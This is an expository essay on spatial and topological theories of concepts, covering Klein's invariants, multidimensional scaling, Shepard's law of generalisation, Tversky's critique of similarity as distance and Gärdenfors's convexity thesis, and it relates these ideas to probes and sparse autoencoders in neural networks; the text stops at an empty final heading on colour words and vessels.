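# Concepts as geometric or topological spaces, and what this means for reading neural representations

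## The kinds of structure a space can have

A concept lets a thinker group things, draw inferences about them and combine it with other concepts. A child with the concept "red" can pick out the ripe tomatoes, conclude that they are not green, and ask for a red bicycle even if she has never seen one. Theories differ on what a concept is. On the traditional view, "red" is a list of conditions that all red things meet and nothing else does. Other philosophers and psychologists treat the possible colours as points in a space and "red" as a region of that space.

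Spatial accounts of concepts differ in how much structure they give the space. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, holds that the space has distances, so that shades of color lying close together look alike. Mormann (2021), in *Prototypes, poles, and tessellations*, replies that a concept needs only an inside and a boundary, not distances. Researchers who look for concepts inside artificial neural networks must also choose how much structure to assume, because a network's internal state is a point in a space too.

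A standard way to compare amounts of structure goes back to Felix Klein's *A Comparative Review of Recent Researches in Geometry* (2008), the English version of a text from 1872. A transformation moves all the points of a space at once. A collection of transformations is a group if doing one member after another always gives a member of the collection, and if the collection also contains the reverse of each member. Klein proposed picking a group and studying the properties that none of its members changes. A larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged.

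School geometry allows shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform enlargements. A triangle keeps its angles under all of these, so its angles count as geometric properties, while its position and size do not. Topology, which Klein knew as *analysis situs*, allows any continuous distortion, so it preserves far fewer properties. *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018) includes remarks by the mathematician Richard Courant comparing the role of this scheme in geometry to that of the periodic table in chemistry. Klein stressed that mathematics leaves open which group of transformations to choose. A theory of concepts has to justify its choice by explaining which changes to the colour space would leave "red" the same concept.

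### From a bare set to angles

A bare set is a collection of points with no arrangement. It is enough to state which shades are red, count them, and form combinations such as "red or blue" and "not red", but it gives no basis for preferring one collection of shades to another. Mormann (1993), in *Natural predicates and topological structures of conceptual spaces*, illustrates this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some fixed date and to blue things otherwise. "Grue" picks out a set just as "green" does, so set theory alone cannot explain why only "green" seems a natural way to sort things.

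A topology specifies which sets of points are open. The empty set and the whole space must be open, and so must any union of open sets and any intersection of finitely many. In familiar spaces, an open set leaves a little room around each of its points. The interior of a region is the largest open set inside it. A point is on the region's boundary if every open set around that point contains something in the region and something outside it. These definitions make it possible to say that a certain crimson is in the interior of red, that a certain reddish orange is on its boundary, or that red is all in one piece, and to ask which colours touch. Mormann compares a spectrum that runs in a line (red, yellow, green, blue, purple) with one that closes into a circle, where purple meets red again. The two spectra have the same five colours and the same "and", "or" and "not" combinations, but they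 differ in whether red and purple are neighbours, which a bare set cannot represent.

Betweenness is a relation among three points, one of which lies between the other two. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. Saying that red is a convex region of colour space is a substantial claim, because it means that every shade between two red shades is also red. In flat space, betweenness is part of affine structure, which also includes straight lines, parallels and midpoints. Affine structure is enough to say that orange is halfway between red and yellow, but not to compare the length of the step from red to orange with that of a step in another direction, such as from red to pink.

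That comparison requires a metric, which gives every two points a distance. The distance is the same in both directions, is zero only from a point to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. With a metric, we can say that scarlet is more like crimson than like pink, or group each shade with the typical colour nearest to it.

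Many metrics can produce the same topology but rank similarities differently. Straight-line distance and "city-block" distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical steps, give the plane the same open sets. But (2,2) is closer to (0,0) than (3,0) is by straight-line distance (2.83 against 3), and farther by city-block distance (4 against 3). Betweenness can also depend on the metric. If "between" means "on some shortest route", then (2,0) lies between (0,0) and (2,2) by city-block distance but not by straight-line distance, so a region can be convex under one metric but not the other.

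An inner product lets us measure the angle between two vectors. The standard inner product multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. Dividing this sum by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An inner product on colour space makes it meaningful to claim that growing lighter and growing redder are perpendicular changes. Every inner product defines a metric, but some metrics, such as city-block distance, don't come from an inner product.

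In ordinary flat space, each of these levels includes the ones before it, but this is not necessarily true in other spaces. Mormann notes that a set can have both a topology and a separate notion of convexity, and that mathematicians then have to impose conditions to make the two compatible.

### Four points under five changes

The four points a = (0,0), b = (2,0), c = (4,0) and d = (0,1) in the plane could represent four shades or four states of a network. The nearest point to a is d, at distance 1. The point b is at distance 2 from a and lies midway between a and c.

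Rotating the plane keeps every distance and angle the same. Enlarging it threefold puts d 3 units from a and b 6 units from a, but d is still the point nearest to a and the angles don't change.

Multiplying the second coordinate by 10, as happens when someone records one of two measurements in millimetres instead of centimetres, moves d to (0,10) and makes b the nearest neighbour of a. The angle at b between the arrows to a and to d grows from about 27 degrees to about 79, but b is still midway between a and c. The rescaling therefore changes how a is classified under a theory that groups the most similar things into a concept, but gives no reason to reclassify a under a theory that uses only betweenness.

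Bending the plane removes more structure. The map that sends each point (x, y) to (x, y + x(4 − x)) leaves a, c and d in place but raises b to (2, 4), so the straight line through a, b and c becomes an arch. Midpoints and convexity are not preserved. But a small loop around b is still a closed loop, with b inside and the other three points outside. Only an arbitrary shuffle of the plane's points, which need not keep neighbouring points close together, destroys that too.

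| Does the change always keep … | distances? | angles and nearest neighbours? | straight lines and midpoints? | neighbourhoods and closed loops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or shift | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniform enlargement | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stretching one coordinate | no | no | yes | yes |
| Smooth bending | no | no | no | yes |
| Arbitrary shuffle | no | no | no | no |

Angles need an inner product, which not every metric provides, but they stay the same under a uniform enlargement, which changes all the distances. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) sort the quantities that researchers compute from neural networks into those unchanged by enlargement, such as cosines and nearest neighbours, and those that also need a fixed scale, such as distances and lengths.

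Klein showed that the properties a larger group of transformations destroys reappear as relations to a fixed figure added to the space. In the stretched plane, the circle of radius 1 around a has become a tall ellipse that passes through d. Treating that ellipse as the unit circle recovers the old distances and makes d a's nearest neighbour again. So a claim about distance concerns a space together with a metric, and someone has to explain where the metric came from. Mormann counts it as an advantage of topology that it needs no such explanation. But one cannot express in purely topological terms which of two shades is more like a third.

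### Activations, features, probes and dictionaries

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In large language models, *d* is in the thousands.

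A feature is, loosely, a property that the activations encode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in the activations or manipulate through them. Others use it for the direction or region of activation space that encodes the property. The distinction matters because a network may encode one property in several ways or not at all.

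The best-known proposal is that features are directions. In early word models, the arrow from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the arrow from "man" to "woman", which suggests that there is one arrow for gender that researchers can add to any suitable word. How well this generalises depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. The linear representation hypothesis is the family of claims that networks encode features as directions or as flat subspaces of more than one dimension.

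To find out whether a property is present in the activations, researchers often fit a linear probe. They collect activations, label each one for the property, and look for weights such that the weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, plus a constant, predicts the label. For a yes-or-no property, the activations that the probe classifies as "yes" all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they fill a convex region. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher describes the property. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes for black against white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer but, as Lee and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, researchers have to change the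 activation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

A probe and a direction are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. In the four-point example, the arrow from a to d is (0,1), and a probe with weights (0,1) reads off the second coordinate, giving 1 at d. After the tenfold stretch, the arrow becomes (0,10), but the probe's weights must shrink to (0, 0.1) to keep giving 1 at d. Yao and colleagues point out that treating the two as the same thing requires choosing an inner product.

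A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that finds directions without labels. It approximates each activation as a fixed starting vector plus a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength, from a large dictionary learned during training. Training rewards approximations that are close to the original activation and use few directions. One such dictionary for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet contained a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength made the model more likely to write about the bridge. The sum needs only affine structure, but the training needs a metric because it measures closeness by straight-line distance. After the tenfold stretch, the same mistake in the second coordinate would count a hundred times as much in the squared error.

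### Two uses of "topological"

Philosophers who call concepts topological usually have categories and typical cases in mind. Mormann's *Topological Aspects of Epistemology and Metaphysics* applies topology to the structures that underlie logic and cognition. In the plane, as in every space with a metric, any two distinct points have open sets around them that do not overlap. The spaces in Mormann's 2021 article lack this property. In the simplest of them, the smallest open set around a shade exactly as close to typical red as to typical orange contains only that shade, typical red and typical orange. Typical red forms an open set on its own. This topology amounts to an order in which a borderline shade ranks below the typical cases it is closest to, and no metric could produce it.

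Data analysts use topology to find out whether a cloud of points, such as activation vectors, forms a ring or surrounds a hole. A finite cloud has no loops until its points are joined, so the analyst links every pair of points within a threshold distance, fills in any triangle whose corners are all linked, and gradually raises the threshold. A loop that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is a sign of a real ring. For the four corners of a square with side 1, a loop appears at threshold 1, when the sides link up, and disappears at about 1.41, when the diagonals link up and the filled triangles cover the square.

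This procedure takes distances as input, even though it outputs only loops and holes. Stretching one coordinate of the square tenfold makes the loop appear at 10 and disappear at about 10.05. The stretch doesn't change the topology of the plane, but it nearly removes the loop from the results.

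## How similarity judgements are turned into distances

Psychologists usually derive the distances in a space of colours or animals from behaviour. They ask people to rate how alike two things are, or they count how often people mistake one for the other. Multidimensional scaling then turns these data into distances by placing each item as a point, so that the more similar people find two items, the closer together their points lie.

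### Placing the points

Suppose people rate how different three drawings are, and the average ratings are 3 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. In a plane, placing A at (0,3), B at (0,0) and C at (4,0) reproduces these ratings exactly. No placement on a line can, because the largest of the three distances would have to equal the sum of the other two, and 3 + 4 is 7, not 5. The best fit on a line puts A and B 2.33 apart and B and C 3.33 apart, with B in the middle, which makes every distance wrong by 0.67.

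Stress measures this misfit. A common version divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared distances and takes the square root. The plane has a stress of 0 and the line a stress of about 0.17. Researchers compute the stress for one dimension, then two, then three, and stop when it is low enough. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) uses the fewest dimensions that bring stress below 0.2, a standard threshold. The line would pass, so the threshold is lenient for only three items. Four items that all differ equally need three dimensions to fit perfectly, as the corners of a tetrahedron.

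Many researchers use a "non-metric" version, which fits only the order of the dissimilarities. The line is then a perfect fit, since A and B are still the closest pair and A and C the farthest apart. The order hardly restricts where three points can go, but it restricts 120 points a great deal because they form 7,140 pairs.

If the finished map uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distances, its axes have no meaning of their own, because rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. Researchers have to look for meaningful directions afterwards. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) describes a space of shapes based on 62 people's ratings of 60 line drawings. Separate ratings of how elongated, curved and tilted the objects looked corresponded to directions in this space. Adding a new drawing would otherwise require people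 to compare it with the others, so Bechberger and Kühnberger trained a neural network to predict a drawing's position from its pixels.

Mistakes need an extra step, because people may take F for E more often than E for F. Suppose that when shown an E, people answer "E" on 80% of trials and "F" on 10%, and when shown an F, they answer "F" on 40% and "E" on 20%. A formula of Shepard's multiplies the two error rates, divides by the product of the two success rates and takes the square root. The similarity of E and F is then √(0.1 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.4)) = 0.25 in both directions, so the asymmetry is removed before scaling begins.

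### Shepard's law

People and animals extend what they learn about one thing to other things like it. The American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far they do so. According to Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, the probability of generalising from one item to another falls off roughly as

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where d is their distance in the psychological space and k sets how fast the curve falls. If k is 1, the probability is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Each step of the same length multiplies it by the same fraction.

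Shepard derived the curve from a problem that any learner faces. A bird that falls ill after eating a berry does not know which other berries to avoid. In Shepard and Kannappan's description, the learner assumes that the first item belongs to a "consequential" region of the space, but knows nothing else about the region's location, size or shape. In one dimension, the region is an interval of length m. If all positions that include the first berry are equally likely, the interval also covers a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/m, or 0 if d is greater than m.

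The learner has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the average probability is 0.71 at distance 1, 0.42 at distance 2, 0.17 at distance 4 and 0.08 at distance 6. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because only the longest intervals can include distant points. If the probability of each length is proportional to m·e^(−m/μ), where m is the length and μ is a constant, the average is exactly e^(−d/μ) at distance d. Other plausible assumptions about length give similar curves.

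Shepard found the exponential pattern in data on geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, with the colour data coming from both people and pigeons. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, reported the same pattern in bees that had learned a food source's distance and direction from a landmark. Non-metric scaling does not impose the exponential shape, because it assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows.

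Marjieh and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 answers to questions such as how likely one animal is to have an invented enzyme if another has it. They placed the photographs in a four-dimensional space and fitted curves to similarity as a function of distance. For the ratings, an exponential accounted for 85% of the variance for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, compared with 78%, 44% and 51% for a straight line. For the enzyme questions, the exponential's advantage was only about two percentage points. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential throughout, so the evidence that the curve flattens is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. The fitted exponentials could also level off above zero. For the enzyme questions about vegetables,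 the curve levelled off at 0.38, whereas Shepard's formula falls to zero.

Some data do not fit an exponential. Nosofsky (1988) reports identification and categorisation experiments in which similarity followed a Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), which is nearly flat close to zero. At distance 0.5, similarity is 0.78 on this curve, compared with 0.61 on the exponential. This may be because the items were so alike that noise in perception blurred their positions.

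Even a perfect exponential fit would not show that learners reason about consequential regions. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the exponential follows from the perceptual scale alone. If adding a constant to all distances leaves the ratios between similarities unchanged, the curve must be exponential. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, derive the law using information distance, which depends on how long a program must be to turn one item into another. Their derivation also covers pictures and sentences that may not fit into any space with a few dimensions, so finding that the law holds is not evidence that items lie in such a space.

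### Integral and separable dimensions

Shepard's law applies with two different metrics. Both are cases of one formula,

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r)^(1/r),

which combines the differences between two items over all dimensions i. With r = 1 it gives city-block distance, and with r = 2 it gives Euclidean distance.

The best-fitting metric depends on whether people can attend to the dimensions separately. Most people can't judge the brightness of a colour while ignoring its saturation, so psychologists call these dimensions integral. The size of a circle and the tilt of a line drawn in it are separable. In a common test, people sort items by one dimension while the other varies at random, which slows them down only if the dimensions are integral. Euclidean distance usually fits better for integral dimensions, and city-block distance for separable ones. Pigeons show the same pattern. City-block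 distance best fitted the responses of birds trained on circle size and line tilt, while Euclidean distance best fitted the responses of birds trained on objects rotated in depth about two axes.

The consequential region explains the difference. If its extent on one dimension is unrelated to its extent on the other, the probability that it covers a second item is the product of two exponentials, e^(−a) × e^(−b) = e^(−(a+b)), where a and b are the differences on the two dimensions. The differences add, as in city-block distance. If regions that are wide on one dimension tend to be wide on the other, the result comes closer to Euclidean distance. In Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, as Bechberger and Kühnberger describe them, distance is Euclidean within a domain (a set of integral dimensions, such as those of colour) and city-block across domains, such as colour and shape.

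The choice of metric also determines whether the direction of the axes matters. The point (1, 1) is at city-block distance 2 from the origin, but rotating it by 45 degrees moves it to (1.41, 0), at distance 1.41. Its Euclidean distance is 1.41 both before and after. A rotation can therefore change which items count as similar when the dimensions are separable (city-block), but not when they are integral (Euclidean).

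### Is similarity symmetric?

The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the assumption that dissimilarity behaves like distance. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he had two groups of 77 people rate the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order in each pair reversed for the second group. On average, people rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. Tversky also asked 69 people which wording they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over "Red China is similar to North Korea".

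The asymmetry also appears in people's mistakes. Tversky and a colleague flashed two block letters in quick succession, one of which was a standard that people knew in advance, and asked whether they were the same. People wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains those of F, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained all the lines of the standard. A distance can't depend on the order of two points, so it can't reproduce this difference, although an error of this size may be acceptable in an approximation. Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

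He proposed to describe each item by a set of features instead of a position. If A and B are the feature sets of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

The three terms cover the features that the items share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. The function f measures how noticeable a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumed that people concentrate on the item they are asked about, so α is greater than β.

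For the letters F and E, f can be the number of lines. E has the same three lines as F, plus one more. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8, and that of E to F is 3 − 0.6 − 0 = 2.4.

Tversky tested the formula on 12 vehicles by asking one group to rate their similarity and another to list their features. Predictions from simple counts of common and distinctive features correlated at 0.72 with the ratings. Accounting for how many people listed each feature raised the correlation to 0.87. *On the similarity of features* argues, however, that people must judge similarity to identify features, so features cannot be the independent starting point that the formula requires.

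Robert Nosofsky, an American psychologist, has defended symmetric similarity by adding a bias to each item. In the letter example, a similarity of 0.25 and a bias that makes "E" twice as attractive an answer as "F" reproduce the error rates of 10% and 20% exactly. Tversky's same-or-different task rules out a preference for one letter's name, but not a bias towards a letter that is easier to perceive or remember. For 20 items, the biases add 19 numbers to fit. They still cannot reproduce every asymmetry, because for any three items, the product of the rates of mistaking the first for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first must equal the product of the three reverse rates.

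The two theories are closer than they look. If the measure of a feature set is the sum of the measures of its parts, Tversky's formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A) − β·f(B).

The first term is symmetric, and each of the other terms depends on only one item, so it works like a bias. We therefore cannot determine from asymmetry alone whether people compare features or positions.

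Carol Krumhansl, also an American psychologist, proposed a correction based on crowding. Her formula, as Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, gives it, is

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + α·D(x) + β·D(y),

where D counts the other items near a point. If d is 2, x has three near neighbours, y has one, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the corrected distance is 3.0 from x to y and 2.6 from y to x. An item can even have a dissimilarity to itself, which helps explain why people recognise some identical pairs as "same" more reliably than others. The correction costs only two weights and a radius that defines "near".

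Krumhansl supported the idea by reanalysing earlier data, such as how often people confused Morse code signals. But in such data, crowded items often differ from the rest in other ways too, so Corter varied the crowding directly. In his first experiment, 51 students in two groups rated the similarity of ellipses. Both groups saw the same nine ellipses, but the first also saw three near-copies of one of them, and the second saw three near-copies of another. The near-copies should have made the copied ellipse seem less similar to the rest, but they had no significant effect. Crowding also had no significant effect in four further experiments with ratings or same-or-different judgements. It had an effect only when people had to name the item they saw, and Corter concluded that crowding affects how people choose an answer rather than similarity itself.

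Asymmetry is less of a problem for a topological theory like Mormann's, because in his spaces a borderline shade ranks below the typical shades closest to it. But Tversky also expects asymmetries between two versions of a figure when neither is the prototype. The simplest of Mormann's spaces can't represent these, because they only separate typical cases from borderline ones.

### Chains of similarity

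The triangle inequality implies that if a is close to b and b is close to c, a cannot be very far from c. Tversky gave a counterexample from the Cold War. Jamaica resembled Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled Russia because of their political ties, but Jamaica and Russia did not seem alike at all.

Tversky acknowledged that the example is not conclusive. Ratings have no fixed zero, and Corter points out that adding a large enough constant to all of them always restores the triangle inequality. For example, dissimilarities of 2, 3 and 9 violate it, since 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which just satisfy it. But a large constant makes all the dissimilarities almost equal, and a space needs many dimensions to hold many nearly equidistant items.

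The curve that converts similarity into distance also affects whether the triangle inequality is violated. Suppose the two close pairs each have similarity 0.5 and the third pair has 0.1. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the inequality holds. Under Shepard's law with k = 1, the distances are 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, and it fails.

Another reply is that people compare Jamaica with Cuba by geography and Cuba with Russia by politics. The two judgements then use different metrics, and the triangle inequality only applies to distances measured with the same metric. This accounts for the example, but if every pair may have its own metric, no set of judgements could count against the theory. A topology imposes no triangle inequality, so the example doesn't count against treating concepts as topological spaces.

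### Similarity that depends on the context

Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%. Tversky argued that people give more weight to features that divide the set into groups. Communist government separates Hungary and Poland from Austria and Sweden in the first set, while being Nordic separates Norway and Sweden from Austria and Hungary in the second.

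Part of the effect may come from asking people to choose between countries. Norway received 26% of the choices, probably in large part from people who would otherwise have chosen Sweden. The Nordic countries together received 49% in the first group and 40% in the second, a much smaller fall than Sweden's alone. Another of Tversky's experiments avoids this problem because people rated the similarity of pairs instead of choosing. Pairs of neighbouring countries received higher average ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent.

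A distance model can represent such changes by giving each dimension an attention weight, as Nosofsky's model of categorisation does. Suppose Sweden differs from Austria by 1 in politics and by 4 in geography, and Hungary by 4 and 1. With weights of 0.7 for politics and 0.3 for geography, Sweden is at a city-block distance of 1.9 and Hungary at 3.1. If the weights are swapped, Hungary is the closer country, at 1.9. With three dimensions, each new context adds two free parameters if the weights must add up to 1. The formula doesn't predict the weights, so the theory still needs something like Tversky's account of grouping. Attention weights also don't explain why similarity judgements can be asymmetric, because a weighted distance is the same in both directions.

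Changing the weights stretches or shrinks the space along its axes, which can change nearest neighbours but not open sets. The shift between Sweden and Hungary is therefore evidence against a fixed metric but not against a fixed topology. If people ignore a dimension, its weight is zero and items that differ only on that dimension become indistinguishable, which does change the topology.

Tversky concluded more generally that similarity is partly a result of classification as well as a basis for it. This is a problem for any theory that derives concepts from similarity, including a topological theory that defines its open sets by closeness to typical cases.

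People can also judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. In one group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and in a second group, 70% chose the Germanies as the more different pair. Distances can't represent both results, because the distance between the Germanies would have to be both smaller and larger than the distance between Ceylon and Nepal. Tversky argues that people know more about the Germanies, and that shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference.

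### Too many items with the same nearest neighbour

Low-dimensional spaces limit how many items can have the same nearest neighbour, and in 1986 Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson used this limit to test spatial models. On a line, the maximum is two, one on each side. In a plane, it is five if there are no ties. If two points p and q in the plane both have x as their nearest neighbour, they are farther from each other than either is from x. The angle between them at x is therefore more than 60 degrees, and six such angles do not fit into 360 degrees. In three dimensions, the maximum is twelve.

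Judgements about a category and its members can easily exceed these limits. If people find apples, pears, plums and a dozen other fruits each more similar to "fruit" than to one another, no three-dimensional map can show this. Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, propose a related check on multidimensional scaling. They count how many other items have each item as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts. Six items that form three mutually nearest pairs score 1. If one of the six is the nearest neighbour of the other five, the score is 26/6, or about 4.3.

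More dimensions raise the limit, but each one adds nearly as many coordinates as there are items. Attention weights don't help, because a stretched Euclidean space is still Euclidean. Krumhansl's correction tends to make the problem worse, because an item close to many others lies in a crowded region, and the correction increases its distance from them. Adding a bias in favour of "fruit" solves the problem and requires only one extra number. A topology has no such limit, and in Mormann's spaces any number of borderline cases can belong with one typical case.

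## Concepts as convex regions

Multidimensional scaling produces a space of colours or animals, but not the categories people divide it into. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions of such a space, meaning that they include everything between any two of their members. English has words for red and for green, for example, but none for a collection of three reds, one grey and a pale yellow. By "natural" he means roughly that people learn the concept easily, communicate well with it and can use it to make predictions, whether or not it matches a division in nature.

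### Domains, properties and concepts

Each dimension of a conceptual space is a way things can differ, such as temperature, pitch or hue. Integral dimensions, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour, together form a domain. Temperature is a domain with one dimension. A conceptual space consists of one or more domains and a distance that represents dissimilarity.

Gärdenfors distinguishes properties from concepts. A natural property, such as red or sour, is a convex region of one domain. A natural concept, such as apple, usually spans several domains. It consists of a region in each domain (colour, shape, taste and so on), a weight for each domain, and information about how the regions are correlated, for example that redder apples tend to be sweeter. The weights depend on the situation, so taste may matter more to someone choosing an apple to eat, and shape to someone drawing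 one. Gärdenfors has stated several versions of the convexity rule, from the most cautious, which covers only properties, to the most general, which covers every natural concept.

### From prototypes to regions

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. Oranges, for instance, seem more typical of fruit than kumquats. Gärdenfors represents each category's most typical case, the prototype, as a point and assigns every other point to the nearest prototype, which divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation.

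Suppose category A has its prototype at (0,0) and category B at (4,3), and distance is Euclidean. The squared distance of the point (1,3) is 1 + 9 = 10 from A and 9 + 0 = 9 from B, so the point belongs to B. If the second dimension counts half as much, the squared distances become 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and 9, and the point belongs to A. Gärdenfors uses such shifts in weight, and uncertainty about where exactly the prototypes lie, to explain why concepts are vague.

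The regions are convex because the boundary is straight. A point (x, y) is equally far from both prototypes if

x² + y² = (x − 4)² + (y − 3)².

The terms x² and y² cancel, which leaves 8x + 6y = 25, the equation of a straight line. With half the weight on the second dimension, the boundary is 8x + 3y = 20.5, which is also straight. The points on one side of a straight line form a half-plane, which is convex. With more prototypes, each category is the overlap of several half-planes, and an overlap of convex regions is convex.

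In a simple model of learning, the prototype is the average of the examples a person has seen. Suppose A's prototype is the average of three examples, and the person then learns that (1,3) is also an A. This one example moves the prototype to (0.25, 0.75) and shifts A's border with B. With equal weights, the squared distance from (1,3) to A's prototype falls from 10 to about 5.6, so the rule now assigns the point to A.

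### Excluding "grue"

Gärdenfors proposed the convexity rule in 1990 as an answer to Goodman's puzzle about "grue" (green if examined before some fixed date, otherwise blue). Before that date, every emerald observed to be green is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman asked what makes green the better prediction.

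To represent grue, we have to add the time of examination to the colour domain. A green stone examined ten years before the date is grue, and so is a blue stone examined two years after it. Halfway between them is a turquoise stone examined four years before the date. This stone is not grue because it is not green, so the region for grue is not convex. Green covers the same range of colours at all times, so it stays convex when we add the time dimension. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had excluded grue with a simpler rule, which bars properties that depend on particular dates or places. Convexity also excludes "red or green", which Carnap's rule allows because it depends on neither.

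Goodman had pointed out that "green" looks just as odd to someone who starts from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and to green things otherwise. This person would define green things as grue if examined before the date and bleen if not. In a space with an axis from grue to bleen, grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors saw the danger that people could choose a space to suit their favourite properties. He answered that the dimensions come from perception. People find two green emeralds alike regardless of when someone examined them, so scaling their similarity judgements gives an axis from green to blue.

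This explains why people expect the next emerald to be green, but Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, objects that it does not justify the expectation. Gärdenfors appeals to evolution, arguing that animals with a misleading sense of similarity would have died out. But before the date, an animal that expects grue emeralds makes the same successful predictions as one that expects green emeralds, so natural selection cannot have favoured either. Scholz concludes that Gärdenfors's position is close to Goodman's own view that we keep using the words that have worked so far.

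The convexity rule also doesn't distinguish real kinds from invented ones, because the concept of an orc can occupy a convex region just as the concept of a horse can. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, therefore propose calling convex concepts "cognitively sparse" instead of natural. Their objection leaves open whether convexity correctly describes the concepts people find easy to use.

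### The arguments for convexity

Gärdenfors's main argument links convexity to prototypes. A convex region has a middle, so we should expect some members to seem more typical than others. Conversely, if people sort things by the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, replies that it would be enough for regions to be star-shaped, which is a weaker condition. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point from which a straight line to any member stays inside the region. A five-pointed star meets this condition but isn't convex, because a straight line between two neighbouring tips runs outside it. Star-shaped regions also have a middle, so they would lead us to expect the same differences in typicality.

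Typicality also varies within concepts that don't form a convex region. In one experiment, people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although an even number lies between any two odd ones. Some convex regions also have no most typical point. Gärdenfors gives the examples of "hot" and "giant", which extend along their dimensions without limit.

A second argument is that convex categories save memory. Someone who divides the three-dimensional colour domain with ten words has to remember only ten prototypes, or 30 numbers, and can classify any other colour by its nearest prototype. But someone who uses city-block distance remembers the same 30 numbers, and the resulting regions may not be convex. Hernández-Conde infers that the memory saving supports sorting by prototypes, not convexity as such.

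He makes the same point about learning from few examples, but convexity has an advantage that he does not discuss. A learner who assumes that "red" is convex can infer from three red examples that every colour in the triangle between them is red. If the learner assumes only that the region is star-shaped, with its centre at one of the three examples, they can infer only that the colours on the two line segments from the centre to the other examples are red. The stronger assumption makes learning faster, provided that most concepts are convex.

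Gärdenfors also argues that convex categories help people communicate. The linguists Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij simulated a game in which a sender sees a randomly chosen point on a disc and sends one of a few signals. The receiver then picks a point, and both players score higher the closer it is to the original. The sender's best strategy is to use the signal whose usual response is nearest, and the receiver's is to answer with a central point of the region for which the sender uses that signal. When neither player can improve by changing only their own strategy, the signals divide the disc into a Voronoi tessellation. The prototypes emerge from the game, so the players don't need to start with them. Hernández-Conde objects that work of this kind by Jäger assumes Euclidean distance, which guarantees that the regions are convex. The game is therefore evidence for sorting by the nearest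 prototype, but it can't show that the regions would be convex under another distance.

Gärdenfors and Massimo Warglien offer a more abstract argument about how two people come to mean the same thing. Suppose each exchange turns one person's understanding of a word into a slightly different one. If the space of meanings is convex and includes its edges, and if exchanges always turn nearby meanings into nearby meanings, a theorem of topology guarantees that at least one meaning stays the same. The convexity assumption applies to the whole space, not to the regions for individual words, and the theorem also holds for any space that can be stretched into a disc or ball without tearing. It fails for a circle of hues, where a rotation by 30 degrees leaves no hue in place.

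### Evidence from colour words and vessels

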